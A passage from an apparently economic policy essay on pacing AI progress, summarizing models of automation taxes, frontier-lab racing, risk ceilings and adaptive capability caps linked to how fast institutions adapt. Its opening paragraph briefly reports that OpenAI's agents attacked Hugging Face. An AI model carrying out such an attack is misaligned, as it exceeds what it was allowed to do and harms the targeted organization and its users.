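The model assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's level and enforce the cap, both of which would be hard to do with AI. It also contains no estimate of the right speed. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave where to set the limit, and who sets it, to democratic debate. They wrote in their 2 June 2026 version that more powerful AI had not caused significant harm and that, with hindsight, the 2023 call for a pause seemed premature. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about six weeks later. Under an adaptive limit,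 a regulator would have taken the attack into account when she next set the cap.

### Slowing automation while workers move

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) study workers displaced by automation, who need time to retrain or find other work. Their pay partly recovers later, but until then they cannot borrow enough against their future income to cover their bills. Firms don't take this into account, so they automate too fast, even for a government that cares only about efficiency, not inequality.

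In a version of the model fitted to American data, including occupational wages since 1980, automation has a half-life of 16 years without a tax and 22 years under the best policy. That policy's tax on automation starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent.

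The best pace in this model is about 27 percent slower than the pace without the tax. Firms do not wait until every displaced worker has recovered, because waiting that long would harm everyone else more than it helped the workers. Help for workers could also replace some of the delay. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements worth about $20,000 per displaced worker would benefit them as much as the tax, though the total cost would far exceed what the United States has budgeted for trade adjustment assistance.

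The overall gain is small and uncertain. The published version puts it at 0.20 percent, but the working paper, *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022), put it at 4 percent, twenty times as much. The 16-year half-life describes the automation of routine work in recent decades. If AI displaced workers much faster, the best slowdown might be larger, but neither version estimates that case.

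### Two models of the frontier

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan of Texas A&M University (no connection to Joshua Gans's model) models three frontier companies racing from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts at nearly everything. Each company gets the full benefit of arriving sooner but bears only part of the extra danger. The race takes 18 months in the model. A common rule that maximized the companies' joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

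The 69 months, about 3.8 times slower than racing, is the closest these models come to a target rate for frontier AI. Gan's model contains no legislatures, courts or workers, so it is a coincidence that this figure is close to the 3.6-fold slowdown that the conversion formula gives for a 48-month lag and tenfold growth when AI doubles every four months. The model also counts only what the companies themselves stand to lose. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from the AI Futures Project. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, the model cannot explain why companies would race as fast as Gan assumes. Surveys of AI researchers that he cites in a companion paper report medians of 5 to 10 percent.

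The race between AI companies does affect how a government would apply a target rate. Gan finds that when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so the industry benefits much less than it would from a rule for everyone. He also expects no slowdown from the White House accord, because it sets no limit on speed.

The companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), examines whether a government can promise to limit both danger and delay. In its main example, the final model is so dangerous that safety research has to reduce the monthly risk 57-fold to meet the ceiling, which means halving it about 5.8 times. With all of a company's computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the company needs at least 17 months. It has 30 months available, 18 for normal development and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were only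 half as productive as assumed, the company would need more than 34 months, and the government would have to break one of its promises.

Institutional lags present the same choice. A government can fix the pace of AI or limit how far AI gets ahead of the rules. If its agencies turn out slower than expected, the first policy lets AI get further ahead, while the second delays AI for longer.

### Where the conversion breaks down

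The time horizon is a poor measure of how much AI disrupts society. It covers mostly software tasks, and moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks may not matter as much to a court or a town's employers as moving from one week to two. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving AI training methods, from the broad ones that most of the economy depends on. If progress sped up only in the narrow ones, a limit based on time horizons could hold back AI that was changing little outside the laboratories. The same limit would not slow the disruption if companies suddenly found many uses for existing models.

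Measurement error could also make the limit unenforceable. At a doubling time of 14.4 months, capability grows about 1.8-fold in a year. If each of two yearly measurements could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a developer that obeyed the limit could appear to have increased its models' capability sevenfold or to have reduced it. The problem is worst for the newest models, which METR already struggles to measure.

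Regulators can count computing power more easily, but better algorithms get more out of the same chips. By one measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, so a fixed cap on training compute would gradually loosen.

The formula also treats the lag as fixed, even though institutions can move faster under pressure, as Congress did with the 1938 drug law. A limit based on ordinary lags could slow AI more than necessary. But a limit based on emergency lags would rely on a disaster happening first and on a bill being ready. It would be safer to use emergency lags only for harms where a government already has a draft rule and an agency able to enforce it.

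Institutions mostly adapt at the same time, so adding up their lags would overstate the total delay. If an agency needs 48 months, the courts need 60 and a training program needs 24, all three are ready after 60 months, not 132. Lags add up only when one step has to wait for another, such as when an insurer waits for a court to settle who is liable. An agency can also start a new rule every year before finishing the last one, and so issue a rule every year, though each would still reflect what officials knew four years earlier.

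Even 60 months may be the wrong figure, because the slowest institution may have little to do with the harm in question. The workers hurt most by Chinese imports had not recovered their careers after 19 years. With *M* at 10, a 19-year lag would require slowing AI progress to one doubling every six years or slightly less. That would make little sense as a response to cyberattacks, where the relevant lag is how long companies take to fix their software. It may not be the best response to job losses either, because wage insurance and training could help sooner.

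Each harm therefore needs its own lag and growth factor, and sometimes its own remedy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping a new technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a time while other sectors use it freely. Such a rule could keep AI out of criminal sentencing for five years without delaying a new drug. It would not help with a danger that arises inside the company training the model, which only a limit on development would address.

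### Letting the limit move

A government could start with an estimated lag and correct it every year. Suppose it assumes 48 months, and its agencies then show they can make working rules in 24. With *M* at 10, the shortest tolerable doubling time falls from 14.4 months to 7.2, and developers may progress twice as fast. The estimate has to include unfinished responses, or the limit will be too loose.

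It could also limit how far AI gets ahead of the newest rules that work, which would not require forecasting the lag. Capability could rise to *M* times the level officials designed those rules for, and no further until better rules were in force. For example, if the current rules were designed for models with a 10-hour time horizon and *M* is 10, developers could go up to 100 hours. Once rules designed for 40-hour models were working, the cap would rise to 400 hours.

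If every set of rules takes *L* months to go from design to working order, and officials always design for the best models of the day, this cap produces the same average pace as the original formula. Its advantage is that it adjusts automatically, since it would rise early if an agency worked quickly and stay where it was if the agency worked slowly.

The cap would also give power to anyone who could block a rule. A few senators could freeze AI development by refusing to vote. Developers, meanwhile, would press for weak rules that counted as progress, so an independent body would have to test whether each rule actually reduced harm, which also takes time. To limit the damage from a stalemate, the cap could rise slowly even without new rules, perhaps doubling every two years. But developers would then get further and further ahead of a legislature that never acted.

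A government could try such a cap on a single harm first. Cyberattacks are a reasonable candidate, because companies can record how long they take to fix a flaw after an AI model finds it. If the typical repair time fell from 90 days to 30, the data would give officials a reason to let developers release stronger hacking tools sooner.
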